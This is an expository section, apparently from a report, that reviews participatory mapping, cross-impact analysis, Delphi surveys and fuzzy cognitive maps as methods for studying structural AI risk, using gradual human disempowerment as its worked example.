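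The difference in what the groups discussed is plausible, since building a causal diagram requires people to talk about causes. The scores are harder to interpret because one group consisted of citizens and the other of officials who already worked on these issues, and the officials met twice as often. Dwyer and Stave also facilitated the model-building group themselves. The scores measure how well people worked together, so they don't show whether the model-building group's recommendations were better.

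McCardle-Keurentjes, Rouwette and colleagues describe a controlled experiment in *Is Group Model Building worthwhile?*, a conference paper on work in progress. Thirteen groups of five drew a causal loop diagram with a facilitator to help them decide on a strategic problem, while 13 other groups worked on the same problem without support. The researchers gave all 130 participants a questionnaire about the process and ran the groups' decisions through a simulation, rather than rely on opinions alone. Neither approach did better overall, but the facilitator's experience and factors related to gender made a difference.

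This result weakens the general claim that drawing a diagram improves decisions. It is weaker evidence about groups like the committee's, because participants in an experiment don't have to live with the outcome, and the method is meant for people whose interests and views conflict. Scott, Cavana and Cameron (2015), in *Recent Evidence On The Effectiveness Of Group Model Building*, called for studies of several real projects at once, with more objective measures alongside surveys. So far, the evidence suggests that participants usually value the process and may talk more about causes, but there is only weak evidence that they make better decisions.

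### Mapping cascading risks in the UK

*Appraising cascading systemic risks, 'watchpoints', and interventions* (Oliver, Doherty and colleagues, 2025) describes SysRisk, a project that applied participatory mapping to risks that spread from one part of society to another. The project covered air quality, biosecurity and food security, and mapped "risk cascades", chains of events that end in harm to people's health in the UK. Participants also looked for interventions and for watchpoints, which are data or monitoring schemes that would show whether a cascade was under way.

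The team recruited 36 experts, 12 for each topic, and 14 team members also took part. To get a mixture of backgrounds, the team estimated each candidate's expertise in politics, economics, society, technology, law and the environment from their research profiles and web pages. But the air-quality group was still stronger on the environment and politics than on the rest, and self-ratings from nine of its members showed that the team had overestimated their political expertise.

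The work went through these stages:

1. Each expert was asked for three short accounts of possible cascades, which would make 108 in all. The team edited and merged the proposals into maps.
2. Each topic group held a workshop to correct its maps and add interventions and watchpoints. The team then merged duplicates and, for food, added recommendations from an existing national review.
3. Participants scored the cascades for likelihood and impact. In a second workshop for each topic, they examined the four that scored highest and discussed whether the interventions would be enough, what stood in their way and what side effects they might have.
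4. In a seventh workshop, participants judged whether interventions for one topic would help or harm the other two, and worked out how to carry some of them out.

The result was 39 cascades (15 on air quality, 14 on biosecurity and 10 on food security) with 681 watchpoints and interventions. Of the 49 biosecurity interventions that participants assessed, 34 would also benefit food security, but only 9 would benefit air quality. Of the 44 air-quality interventions, 22 would help food security, though 12 of those depended heavily on context. Participants found very few clear cases in which reducing one risk would increase another.

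Interventions that helped with several risks tended to be vague about who should act and who should pay. One was to encourage people to eat fewer animal products. In the last workshop, participants turned this into a subsidy for healthy vegetarian and vegan food, and named livestock farmers as possible losers.

The figure of 681 measures the groups' output over a 12-month project, not its accuracy. Nobody has yet tested whether the watchpoints would give a warning in time, and Oliver and colleagues think the watchpoints need to be built into models of system resilience. They also admit that some important watchpoints may be known only in closed settings, such as the government's national security assessments. A map of structural AI risk would have the same difficulty, because AI companies hold much of the data on how people use their systems.

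Participants tended to discuss risks that were in the news, such as labour shortages and protests about home insulation, and paid less attention to others, such as cybersecurity risks from AI in the food, air-quality and biosecurity systems. A more important limit of the method for AI is that the cascades were mostly straight chains, and the project largely left out risks that compound one another. A group that used the same procedure to map gradual disempowerment could list many causes and miss the loops. The facilitator could reduce this danger by asking, at the end of each chain, whether the harm affects anything near the start.

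### AI agents and people in a Futures Wheel

Experts are expensive to assemble and slow to produce a list, so some researchers have tried using language models as participants. *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026) does this with the Futures Wheel, a brainstorming method in which participants write an event in the centre of a page and ask what would happen next. They write the answers around it, ask the same question about each answer, and usually stop after three rounds.

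Fröhling and colleagues applied the method to four uses of AI: a companion chatbot, a talking toy, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an imagined app that connects people who want assisted dying with providers. Six AI agents worked separately on each use. All ran on GPT-4.1 mini, but each was given a short description of a different attitude, such as "alarmed", "curious" or "enthusiastic". In a pilot without these attitudes, over 90 per cent of the final consequences were risks. The researchers ran the method 30 times for each use. On average, the agents produced between 86 and 110 consequences per run, and removing benefits and duplicates left between 27 and 47 different risks.

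For comparison, 42 experts and 42 laypeople filled in Futures Wheels. Twenty-four from each group worked without AI, while the others could ask an AI system for suggestions. A separate panel of 290 experts rated the risks without knowing their source; 170 rated the agents' risks and 120 rated the people's. Seven senior specialists also rated risks and discussed the agents' lists in interviews.

| | AI agents | People without AI |
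|---|---|---|
| Different risks per use | 27 to 47 on average | 7 to 17 from experts, 14 to 20 from laypeople |
| Share that expert raters judged systemic | 93 per cent | 12 to 43 per cent in most cases |
| Novelty | Moderate | Low |
| Likelihood and severity | Rated likely and serious | Rated higher still |

The seven specialists judged about 75 per cent of the agents' risks systemic, a lower share than the expert panel did. People who could ask for AI suggestions produced about as many risks as the agents, but raters considered far fewer of them systemic.

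Part of the gap may come from wording. The agents used institutional phrases such as "regulatory fragmentation", while a layperson wrote that people could lose their jobs. Job losses can be systemic if enough people suffer them, but the sentence doesn't sound systemic. The agents' instructions for the last round also included a definition taken from EU rules on AI, and the raters judged whether a risk was systemic by a definition from the same source. The agents' high score therefore partly shows that they wrote to fit the definition.

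In the interviews, the specialists rejected some of the agents' risks because those risks would apply to any AI system, and others because the causal claim was implausible. One doubted that griefbots could cause social cohesion to collapse. The specialists also added 19 risks. One asked what would happen if a child told the toy about abuse and nobody at school or in the police heard of it. Another pointed to electronic waste from discarded toys, a kind of environmental risk that the agents had missed.

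Fröhling and colleagues recommend using agents to widen the list of risks and people to judge it. The recommendation fits their results, but they used a small, cheap model from 2025, and stronger models might need less correction. They also warn that people who rely on AI for ideas may lose the ability to come up with their own and may gradually hand over moral responsibility. This is the "shifting the burden" pattern in risk assessment itself.

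Every participant worked alone, so the study does not show how agents compare with a group. It also did not ask anyone to draw loops. A Futures Wheel branches outwards, so it might lead from griefbots to a decline in shared mourning and then to loneliness. An arrow from loneliness back to greater use of griefbots would close a reinforcing loop, but a Futures Wheel has no arrows that lead back.

### Maps that language models draw from text

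A language model can also turn a written account into a causal loop diagram. In *From text to map* (2024), Hosseinichimeh and colleagues tested such a program on 20 texts from the system dynamics literature and on 30 people's written answers about a short scenario. The program found about 60 per cent of the links and loops in diagrams made by human modellers. Liu and Keith reported in 2025 that a model with carefully designed instructions could match expert diagrams for simple textbook examples.

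The textbook result may overstate the models' ability, because their training data probably included such examples. Both tests scored the output against a human modeller's diagram, so a high score means that the program read the text as a modeller would, not that the causes in the text are real. Errors also matter more than the percentages suggest, because one missing arrow breaks a loop and one wrong sign changes its type.

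For a workshop, the most useful application may be drafting maps from interviews with people who cannot attend. Those people would still have to check the draft, and they might accept an arrow they would never have drawn themselves.

### Absent people, false agreement and the facilitator

Rouwette and colleagues tentatively estimate that building a full numerical model takes each participant at least 13 to 18 hours. A civil servant can take part during working hours, but a cleaner with two jobs probably can't spare the time. SysRisk's experts came from universities, government, business and charities, and Oliver and colleagues suggest that future exercises consider including the public where a question involves value judgements.

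Leaving out affected people changes the content of the map as well as its fairness. In the Futures Wheel study, laypeople described threats to individuals, such as someone using the assisted-dying app against a person who did not want to die. A committee without benefit claimants might draw an arrow from redistribution to political influence but overlook the fear of losing a payment.

One way to account for absent groups in participatory systems mapping is to ask participants what those groups would care about. This takes little effort, but a tax official's guess about claimants may be wrong, and nobody in the room can correct it. It is better to hold separate workshops and combine the maps, which also spares employees from having to contradict their employer. Neither method helps represent people who are too young to attend, although they will live with the result longest.

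A group can also appear to agree when it does not. People defer to a senior colleague, get tired or use the same word to mean different things. In SysRisk, participants understood food security differently, and some equated it with national self-sufficiency. In the committee's workshop, "political influence" could mean votes to one person and the power to strike to another, yet both would accept the same arrow.

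The usual evaluations make this problem worse because they count consensus as success. Rouwette and colleagues recorded it as a desired outcome, and Dwyer and Stave scored their groups on it. A workshop that uncovered a deep disagreement about whether AI weakens democracy might do its job and still score badly. McCardle-Keurentjes and colleagues mention a related tension in group model building, between a model that explains a problem objectively and one that records what the participants agree on.

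Defenders of the method can reasonably reply that a diagram makes disagreement easier to find, because people have to commit to a sign for each arrow, and that participatory systems mapping keeps conflicting beliefs on the map as labels. But people can still stay silent. Organisers could check for this by privately asking each participant, a week later, to add the signs to a copy of the map that has none. If all 12 accepted an arrow as positive in the room and four now mark it negative, the agreement was false.

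Facilitators influence the result when they choose which remarks become arrows, how to name a variable and when to end a discussion. The SysRisk team had even more influence because it merged the experts' proposals before the groups met and edited the maps afterwards. The controlled experiment also suggests that workshops succeed partly because of experienced facilitators rather than the diagrams.

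Scripts, divided roles and letting participants draw the map all limit this influence. Organisers can also record every merged or deleted variable so that others can question the decision. The most informative check would be to have two facilitators put the same question to two similar groups. If a loop appeared in only one map, it might be there because of the facilitator or one persuasive participant. If it appeared in both, the belief behind it would be more widely shared, though it could still be mistaken.

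### No participatory map of gradual disempowerment

Nobody appears to have published a full participatory mapping of gradual disempowerment, in which the people affected help to choose the question, draw the loops and analyse the result. The closest exercises relied on experts and had other aims. Cremer and Whittlestone's causal graphs were meant to find early warning signs of AI progress, and the model by Clarke and colleagues contains no loops. But SysRisk went from recruitment to analysed maps within a year, which suggests that a first attempt at mapping gradual disempowerment would be feasible.

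## Cross-impact analysis

A finished causal map shows which causal links its makers believe exist, but not which outcomes can occur together. For example, it doesn't show whether people could keep their political influence after losing their economic influence. Cross-impact analysis is a family of methods for answering such questions. Experts judge how each development would affect each of the others, and a computer works out which combinations fit those judgements. The original method expresses the judgements as probabilities, while a later one, cross-impact balances, uses scores.

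### Gordon and Helmer's method

Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed the method in 1966 and first used it in a game, as Gordon (1994) recounts in *Cross-Impact Method*. The Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company gave away thousands of copies as a promotion. Each card described a future event and its probability, and players rolled a twenty-sided die to decide whether the event happened. If it did, they turned the card over to see how it changed the chances of other events. Players could also invest in an event to make it more likely. Sometimes the best investment was in an event they cared little about, because it would help to bring about the one they wanted.

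Gordon and a colleague turned the game into a computer program in 1968. In the later form that Gordon describes, the method has six steps:

1. Experts estimate the probability that each event will occur by a given year.
2. For every pair of events, they estimate the new probability of one if the other occurs.
3. The program picks an event at random and draws a random number to decide whether it occurs.
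4. It adjusts the chances of the other events accordingly and picks the next one.
5. When it has decided every event, it records the result and starts again, many times over.
6. The share of runs in which an event occurs becomes its new probability.

The adjustment uses odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. In one of Gordon's examples, an event has a probability of 25 per cent, or odds of 0.33. Experts think that a second event would raise this to 60 per cent, or odds of 1.5, so the program multiplies the first event's odds by 4.5 whenever the second occurs. However large the odds become, the probability stays below 100 per cent, even when several favourable events occur together.

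To test a policy, analysts change a probability and run the program again. Gordon illustrates this with five possible events in the chemical industry. When he makes increased government intervention certain, the chance that companies get declining returns on conventional research rises from 20 to 29 per cent. Yet his input for that chance, given government intervention, was 40 per cent. The gap probably arises because the program takes the events in random order. In about half of the runs, it determines what happens to research returns before it reaches government intervention, so the intervention cannot affect them. The average of 20 and 40 is 30, close to the program's result.

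The program also determines each event's outcome only once per run, so a reinforcing loop cannot repeat, as it would in gradual disempowerment. Other researchers adapted the method to variables that change over time. This made it more like fuzzy cognitive maps, in which a formula updates weighted variables step by step.

### When the probabilities do not fit together

Experts can easily give probabilities that contradict each other. Suppose they see a 60 per cent chance that AI will decide most benefit claims in a country by 2035, and a 50 per cent chance that claimants will by then have a legal right to a human decision. Asked how likely the right would be if AI decided most claims, they answer zero. But out of 100 equally likely futures, AI decides most claims in 60 and claimants have the right in 50. These add up to 110, so at least 10 futures must have both. The answer must therefore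 be between 10 in 60 (17 per cent) and 50 in 60 (83 per cent).

Gordon derives a general rule from the same numbers. If P(n) and P(m) are the initial probabilities of two events, the probability of n given m must lie between (P(n) + P(m) − 1) / P(m) and P(n) / P(m), and also between 0 and 1. He considers violations useful because the experts learn that one of their judgements was wrong and have to decide which.

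The rule applies only if the initial probabilities already allow for the other events. In some studies, experts instead judge each event as if none of the others had occurred, and the program adds the interactions. An expert who misunderstands which of the two probabilities to estimate will give the wrong one.

Judgements that pass Gordon's test can still contradict each other. In his chemical example, a sixfold rise in the use of plastics has a probability of 15 per cent, and increased government intervention has a probability of 20 per cent. The rise in plastics would increase the chance of intervention to 30 per cent, which implies that both events occur in 4.5 per cent of futures (30 per cent of 15). Intervention would reduce the chance of the rise in plastics to 10 per cent, which implies that both occur in 2 per cent (10 per cent of 20).

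The two estimates make sense as causal claims, though. More plastic leads to demands for regulation, and regulation limits the use of plastic, which is a balancing loop. Conditional probabilities cannot express this, because if conditioning on one event makes another more likely, conditioning on the second must also make the first more likely. Applying the method to gradual disempowerment would raise the same difficulty, because AI substitution increases public opposition, which in turn reduces substitution.

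The method is also laborious. Ten events require 90 conditional probabilities and 40 events require 1,560, and Gordon suggests that the experts may lose concentration before they finish. The estimates cover only pairs of events, although three or more may interact. Gordon adds that nobody has proved that people judge conditional probabilities more accurately than ordinary ones.

### Cross-impact balances

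In 2006 Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle published a version of cross-impact analysis that does not use probabilities. According to the *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab* page of ZIRIUS, the University of Stuttgart centre that developed the method, it suits topics that people understand only qualitatively but that are too complex to think through unaided. It is typically used in energy, climate and sustainability research.

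Each factor in the analysis has a few possible states, such as low, medium and high. Experts score how strongly each state of one factor promotes or hinders each state of another, for example from −3 to +3. Ross and Ross (2026) set out the calculation in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*:

1. Choose a combination, with one state for each factor.
2. For each factor, add up the scores that the current states of the other factors give to each of its possible states.
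3. Check whether the factor's current state has the highest total, or ties for it.
4. If every factor passes, the combination is consistent.
5. Repeat this for the other combinations.

A consistent combination is like a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only their own move. The influences can form loops, which a Bayesian network does not allow. But the method does not assign probabilities, so it can show that two futures are consistent without showing which is more likely.

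### Three domains that stand or fall together

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state together, because each loss makes the others worse. Cross-impact balances could represent this as follows, using invented scores. Economic, cultural and political influence are each either held or lost, and the state of one adds points to the same state in the others it affects. The economic state adds 1 point to the matching cultural state and 2 to the matching political state. The cultural state adds 1 point to the matching political state, and the political state adds 1 point to the matching state in each of the other two. If people lose economic influence, for example, "lost" gains 2 points in politics.

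Three domains with two states each give eight combinations. Each score in the table gives the points for "held" first, then the points for "lost".

| Economic | Cultural | Political | Economic score | Cultural score | Political score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held | Held | Held | 1–0 | 2–0 | 3–0 | Consistent |
| Held | Held | Lost | 0–1 | 1–1 | 3–0 | Economic and political fail |
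| Held | Lost | Held | 1–0 | 2–0 | 2–1 | Cultural fails |
| Held | Lost | Lost | 0–1 | 1–1 | 2–1 | Economic and political fail |
| Lost | Held | Held | 1–0 | 1–1 | 1–2 | Economic and political fail |
| Lost | Held | Lost | 0–1 | 0–2 | 1–2 | Cultural fails |
| Lost | Lost | Held | 1–0 | 1–1 | 0–3 | Economic and political fail |
| Lost | Lost | Lost | 0–1 | 0–2 | 0–3 | Consistent |

In the second row, people have lost political influence but kept economic and cultural influence. Political influence fails because "held" has 3 points and "lost" has none. Economic influence fails because its only point comes from politics and goes to "lost". Cultural influence passes on a tie.

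Only the first and last rows are consistent, and any positive strengths would give the same two rows. Economic influence is affected only by political influence, so the two must match, and culture must then match both. The example therefore assumes its conclusion by making every domain push the others towards its own state.

If one of those pushes goes the other way, the result changes. Jedlička expects people who lose their economic position to organise and fight back. Suppose that losing economic influence therefore gives its 2 points to "held" in politics, while everything else stays the same. In the last row, "held" then beats "lost" by 2 to 1 in politics, so only the first row is consistent. In this small model, the dispute between Jedlička and Kulveit and colleagues is about how economic loss affects politics. The method can show how much the result depends on that effect, but evidence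 for the effect has to come from elsewhere.

The same scores can also show where an inconsistent combination leads if each domain moves to its highest-scoring state and stays put on a tie. Suppose people have lost only their political influence, as in the second row. If politics changes first, they regain it and end up in the first row. If the economy changes first, they lose economic influence, then cultural influence, and end up in the last row. The outcome therefore depends on which domain responds faster, which the scores don't measure. If all domains change at the same time, which is the standard rule, people regain political influence and lose economic influence in one step, then the reverse in the next, and the model never settles.

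### A guarantee of political rights

Adding a guarantee of political rights gives 4 points to "held" in politics. "Lost" can get at most 3 points there, so the four rows in which people have lost political influence are all inconsistent, including the one in which they have lost everything. In the other four rows, political influence pushes economic influence towards "held", which rules out the two rows in which people have lost economic influence. Cultural influence then has 2 points for "held" and none for "lost", which rules out the third row and leaves only the first consistent.

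This result depends on the guarantee's strength. If it were worth 3 points, "held" and "lost" would tie in the last row, and the future in which everything is lost would be consistent again. On a scale that ends at +3, no single guarantee could rule out that future, and it would take two, such as a constitution and independent courts worth 2 points each.

The guarantee also makes the model implausibly optimistic. In the model, people who start with no influence regain political influence first, then economic and finally cultural influence. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a loss of influence could be permanent. The model rules this out only because the guarantee comes from outside it and nothing that happens to people can weaken it.

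A government might honour the guarantee only while citizens have enough political influence to insist on it. The analysis can represent this by adding the guarantee as a fourth factor, which is either "honoured" or "ignored". Political influence gives 1 point to "honoured" if people hold it and to "ignored" if they have lost it. An ignored guarantee gives no points to anything. Two combinations are then consistent. In one, people hold all three kinds of influence and the government honours the guarantee. In the other, they have lost all three and the government ignores it. A committee using the method to compare safeguards would therefore need to ask what keeps each safeguard in force.

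### Proposals and uses for AI

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviews ten risk assessment techniques from other industries for companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or outperforms people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. One is cross-impact analysis, which the paper suggests a company could use to study competition. Experts would estimate how likely rivals are to release new models, raise money or face new competitors, and how each event would affect the others. The company could then test how releasing its own model would change these estimates.

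Koessler and Schuett "recommend" that companies use causal mapping but only "encourage" cross-impact analysis. They found theoretical arguments for its accuracy but no empirical studies, and they note that a thorough analysis can take several months. They also warn that drawing random values many times focuses attention on the most likely futures and may neglect catastrophes. Cross-impact balances largely avoid this problem if the analyst checks every combination, because unlikely futures get the same test as likely ones. Koessler and Schuett still prefer probabilities to scores. That makes sense for a company deciding about a release next month, but experts have much less evidence for estimating how a loss of cultural influence would affect politics decades from now.

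The main example in the review is a survey of experts from the public and private sectors, which Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) report in *Examining the Differential Risk from High-level Artificial Intelligence*. The experts classified possible AI developments by impact and likelihood. Koessler and Schuett describe the study as cross-impact analysis and summarise four groups of futures that came out of it:

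- Progress is slow and AI spreads widely, while countries turn inwards and protect their own industries.
- Progress is moderate, and power passes from states to several leading AI companies.
- Progress is moderate, and many less capable systems spread through different parts of the economy.
- Progress is fast and centralised, and begins in a non-Western country.

The second group is closest to gradual disempowerment, but it concerns which organisations hold power. People could lose influence over their lives whether states or companies held more power. To cover this, a study would need factors such as whether the state depends on its citizens' taxes. Kilian later proposed wargames for structural risk, in which participants make decisions within a scenario and see how others respond. Groups of futures like these could provide the scenarios.

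Some researchers have applied cross-impact balances to problems that resemble structural AI risk. Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* describes how the institute uses the method to model interacting global crises. Each global system is a factor, and the analysts look for stable combinations of their states. Wildt and Schweizer explored using the method for scenarios of how people's values change. They point out that values are hard to observe directly and that people sometimes disagree about how to define them in a particular case. Cultural influence has the same problem, since two experts could agree that losing it has a score of 1 but disagree about what counts as losing it.

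### A panel simulated by one language model

Because scoring takes so much work, Ross and Ross gave it to a language model. In their study of Germany's energy transition, which has not been peer reviewed, a single model (Gemini 3 Flash Preview) simulated five experts with different specialities. They told it to make the experts argue and not agree too quickly. The simulated panel chose 15 factors with three states each, which required 1,890 scores and allowed more than 14 million combinations, so Ross and Ross sampled possible paths to 2050 instead of checking every combination.

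They also had the panel rate its confidence in each score from 1 to 5, then varied the scores at random from run to run, with larger variations where confidence was low. The same could be done with the guarantee of political rights. At the lowest confidence level, the standard deviation is 1.5 points. If the guarantee's 4 points followed a bell curve with that standard deviation and the other scores stayed fixed, it would fall below 3 in about a quarter of runs, and losing everything would be consistent again. At the highest confidence level, where the standard deviation is 0.2 points, this would almost never happen.

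Ross and Ross kept transcripts of more than 250,000 words, so others can look up the reason for any score. Readers can find bad arguments in the transcripts, but the five characters were all played by one model and may share blind spots, which would be harder to notice. Ross and Ross also warn that a consistent combination does not necessarily make a coherent story. Their cross-impact model identifies states in which a system settles and does not explicitly represent a sudden break with the existing order. For gradual disempowerment, it could help identify a stable future in which people have little influence, but it would be less useful for finding out how a society got there.

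### The Delphi study of 272 experts

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used a different method to survey expert opinion on AI risks. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. Koessler and Schuett "strongly recommend" this technique and report that for near-term forecasts it usually does better than averaging separate opinions or holding an unstructured discussion. They found only one study of its long-term accuracy, a 30-year exercise on the US mental health profession in which the panel was right on 14 of 18 scenarios.

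Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over the next five years, in three rounds in late 2025. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as more than a million deaths or losses of over $100 billion, if organisations and governments took no extra measures. With practical safety measures in place, five risks stayed above 10 per cent, including power centralisation, and inequality and unemployment. Saeri and colleagues stress that these figures summarise what the experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

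The experts rated each risk separately, judging its likelihood and severity, which people and sectors were vulnerable to it, and who was responsible for dealing with it. They did not rate how much one risk would raise or lower another. Yet the risks clearly interact. The study defines competitive dynamics as a race that makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems, which means much of the harm from this race would come through other risks on the list, such as dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some of their categories overlap.

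Calculating the overall danger requires knowing how the risks interact, as well as their separate ratings. If 18 risks each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85 per cent. If the catastrophes always occurred together, the chance would be 10 per cent. The ratings also cannot show whether reducing one risk would reduce several others, which a government with a limited budget would most want to know.

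A follow-up study could ask experts directly how the risks interact. Twenty-four risks form 552 ordered pairs, too many for one person to judge, but if each of the 272 experts judged 20, each pair would get an average of almost ten judgements. The organisers could ask for probabilities, as Gordon and Helmer did, and check them against the ratings the experts have already given. Scores would be easier to give than probabilities and could represent two risks that affect each other in opposite directions, such as AI substitution provoking the opposition that limits it.

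## Fuzzy cognitive maps

A fuzzy cognitive map is a causal map in which every arrow has a weight and a simple formula repeatedly updates the variables. It starts from one situation and runs until the values settle, if they do, whereas cross-impact balances search for internally consistent futures. The map's output looks like a forecast, but the analyst's choice of formula can affect it more than the weights do.

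### From signs to weights

In the 1970s the political scientist Robert Axelrod used signed causal maps to study how politicians reason. Signs alone cannot determine the net effect when two paths have opposite signs, as the paths through public opposition and lobbying do in the nine-variable map of gradual disempowerment.

In 1986 the engineer Bart Kosko proposed giving each arrow a number between −1 and 1, and each variable a value that changes. "Fuzzy" is a term from logic for things that are true to a degree. *Beyond DAGs* (Osoba and Kosko, 2019) distinguishes such degrees from probabilities. A weight of −0.6 means a fairly strong negative influence, not a 60 per cent chance of one. According to *The Agentic Leash* (Panda, Adigun and Kosko, 2026), Kosko based his first published map on a 1982 newspaper article by Henry Kissinger about peace in the Middle East.

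### The update formula

To find a variable's next value, the computer multiplies the current value of each cause by the weight of its arrow, adds the results and puts the sum through a squashing function, which keeps it within fixed limits:

next value of j = f(w₁ × A₁ + w₂ × A₂ + … )

Here A₁ and A₂ are the current values of j's causes, and w₁ and w₂ are the weights of their arrows to j. The computer updates all the variables at once, then repeats the calculation with the new values.

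Stylios and Groumpos (2004), in *Modeling Complex Systems Using Fuzzy Cognitive Maps*, use a version with memory, which adds the variable's own current value to the sum:

next value of j = f(Aⱼ + w₁ × A₁ + w₂ × A₂ + … )

Memory matters most for a variable that has no causes in the map, because without memory the variable loses its starting value after one step.

Two squashing functions are common. The hyperbolic tangent, or tanh, gives values between −1 and 1 and leaves small numbers almost unchanged, so tanh(0.1) is about 0.1 but tanh(2) is about 0.96. The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(x − h))), gives values between 0 and 1, where λ sets how steep the curve is and h shifts it sideways. *A Review on Methods and Software for Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* (Felix, Nápoles and colleagues, 2017) reports that many analysts use λ = 1 and h = 0 without considering the effect. These settings turn a sum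 of zero into 0.5, so in a map with no memory, a variable that starts at zero becomes active after one step even if nothing has acted on it. This is hard to justify to the experts who drew the map.

The values may settle at a fixed point, where another update changes nothing. They may also repeat in a cycle or, with a continuous function such as tanh, vary without any pattern. *Dynamics of Classical Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* (2024) points out that an analyst cannot assume a map will settle.

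### Three variables and two futures

The example below uses three variables from the map of gradual disempowerment and invented weights:

- AI substitution to citizens' political influence: −0.6
- Citizens' political influence to protective policy: +0.7
- Protective policy to AI substitution: −0.5

This loop is reinforcing because it has two minus signs. On the tanh scale, 0 can stand for today's level, 1 for the highest level anyone considers possible and −1 for the lowest. Suppose the map uses tanh and memory, and substitution starts at 0.8 while influence and policy start at 0.2. The next value of influence is tanh(0.2 − 0.6 × 0.8), or tanh(−0.28), which is −0.27. The table shows the first steps from this start and from a start with all three variables at 0.5. Each cell lists substitution, influence and policy in that order.

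| Step | Start with high substitution | Start with equal values |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.60, −0.27, 0.33 | 0.24, 0.20, 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.41, −0.56, 0.14 | −0.10, 0.05, 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.33, −0.67, −0.25 | −0.41, 0.11, 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.43, −0.70, −0.62 | −0.62, 0.34, 0.60 |
| End | 0.87, −0.89, −0.91 | −0.87, 0.89, 0.91 |

If substitution starts high, people end up with little influence and weak protection. Starting from equal values gives the exact opposite. In the first case, substitution falls for three steps before it rises, because policy is still above today's level. Someone who stopped the calculation at step 3 might conclude that the rules were working.

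The starting values that lead to the same end state form that state's basin of attraction. If influence and policy both start at 0.2, starting substitution at 0.4 leads to the future with little influence, and starting it at 0.3 leads to the future with a lot of influence. Workshop participants could not measure a country's current substitution precisely enough to know which side of the boundary between the two basins the country is on.

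### Why the logistic version always ends in one place

With the logistic function (λ = 1, h = 0) and no memory, every starting state ends at 0.43 for substitution, 0.44 for influence and 0.58 for policy. The two starting states in the table are within 0.01 of each other after two steps.

The difference between the two starts shrinks because the logistic curve is shallow. At its steepest, the curve passes on only a quarter of any change in the sum. The two starts differ by 0.3 in substitution, which changes the sum for influence by 0.6 × 0.3, or 0.18, and influence itself by at most a quarter of that, 0.045. The strongest arrow in the map has a weight of 0.7, so each step reduces any difference between two starts to at most 17.5 per cent of its size. After three steps, less than 1 per cent remains. Mathematicians call such a rule a contraction, and Felix and colleagues describe proofs that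 use this idea to show when a map must have a single end point.

Tanh with memory, by contrast, amplifies small changes. Near the middle of the scale, tanh passes on almost the whole sum. Memory keeps each variable's own previous value in that sum, and the loop adds to it. The sizes of the three weights multiply to 0.21, whose cube root is 0.59, so a small push in the direction the loop reinforces grows by about 59 per cent at each step until tanh's squashing stops the growth.

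Both features are necessary here, as the ends of all four versions show:

| Function | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, λ = 1 | 0.43, 0.44, 0.58 | 0.54, 0.56, 0.76 |
| Tanh | 0, 0, 0 | 0.87, −0.89, −0.91 or −0.87, 0.89, 0.91 |

All four versions have the same arrows and weights. If the results were treated as forecasts, tanh with memory would mean that a country can become trapped in a state where people have little influence. The other three would mean that it always leaves such a state, however bad the start. Whether a loss of influence can be permanent is one of the main disputes about gradual disempowerment, and here the choice of formula determines the answer without any evidence.

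Different weights would not change this. With tanh and memory, any reinforcing loop through these three variables has two opposite end states, however weak its arrows are. If all three weights were a tenth as large, the values would still settle on opposite sides of zero, about 0.4 away from it instead of about 0.9. With the logistic function and λ = 1, no weights between −1 and 1 on these arrows could produce more than one end state.

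Raising λ makes the logistic curve steeper and can give a map several possible end states. Knight, Lloyd and Penn (2014), in *Linear and sigmoidal fuzzy cognitive maps*, give a two-variable example that has one fixed point when λ is small and seven when it is large, three of them stable. According to *Classification and Feature Transformation with Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* (2021), the λ below which a single end state is guaranteed falls quickly as a map gains variables. A λ low enough to guarantee a single end state in a small map may therefore not guarantee one in a map of 80 variables.

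Researchers disagree about whether a map should always settle at the same end point. Knight and colleagues prefer a single stable end point, because starting values in a workshop are rough and a slight change in them should not reverse the result. *Measuring Implicit Bias Using SHAP Feature Importance and Fuzzy Cognitive Maps (2023)* describes a formula whose end point depends on the starting values, since a map that always ends in the same place cannot show what would happen from a different start. Both positions are reasonable for their purposes, but for structural AI risk the number of possible end points is itself in question, so an analyst should not fix it for convenience.

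### Testing a policy

Analysts usually test a policy by holding its variable at a chosen value while the others change, which Osoba and Kosko call clamping. In the version with tanh and memory, permanently holding protective policy at a modest 0.2 brings substitution to −0.61 and influence to 0.83 from every start, including the one that led to little influence without clamping.

Like the fixed guarantee of political rights in the cross-impact example, clamping shows only what a rule would do if nobody could weaken it.

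### Getting weights from people

In a participatory exercise, the group first agrees on the variables and arrows, as in the workshops described earlier, and then rates each arrow as weak, medium or strong. Knight and colleagues describe a study of bio-based energy in the Humber region of England, in which participants named 16 concepts and 27 links and ranked the links by importance to set their strengths. They judged, for example, that more bio-based energy would have a medium positive effect on jobs. Experts can also give weights as verbal if-then rules, which *Interpretable Synthetic Medical Tabular Data Generation for Clinical Decision Support* (2026) describes as typical. An expert might say that if substitution is high, political influence falls sharply.

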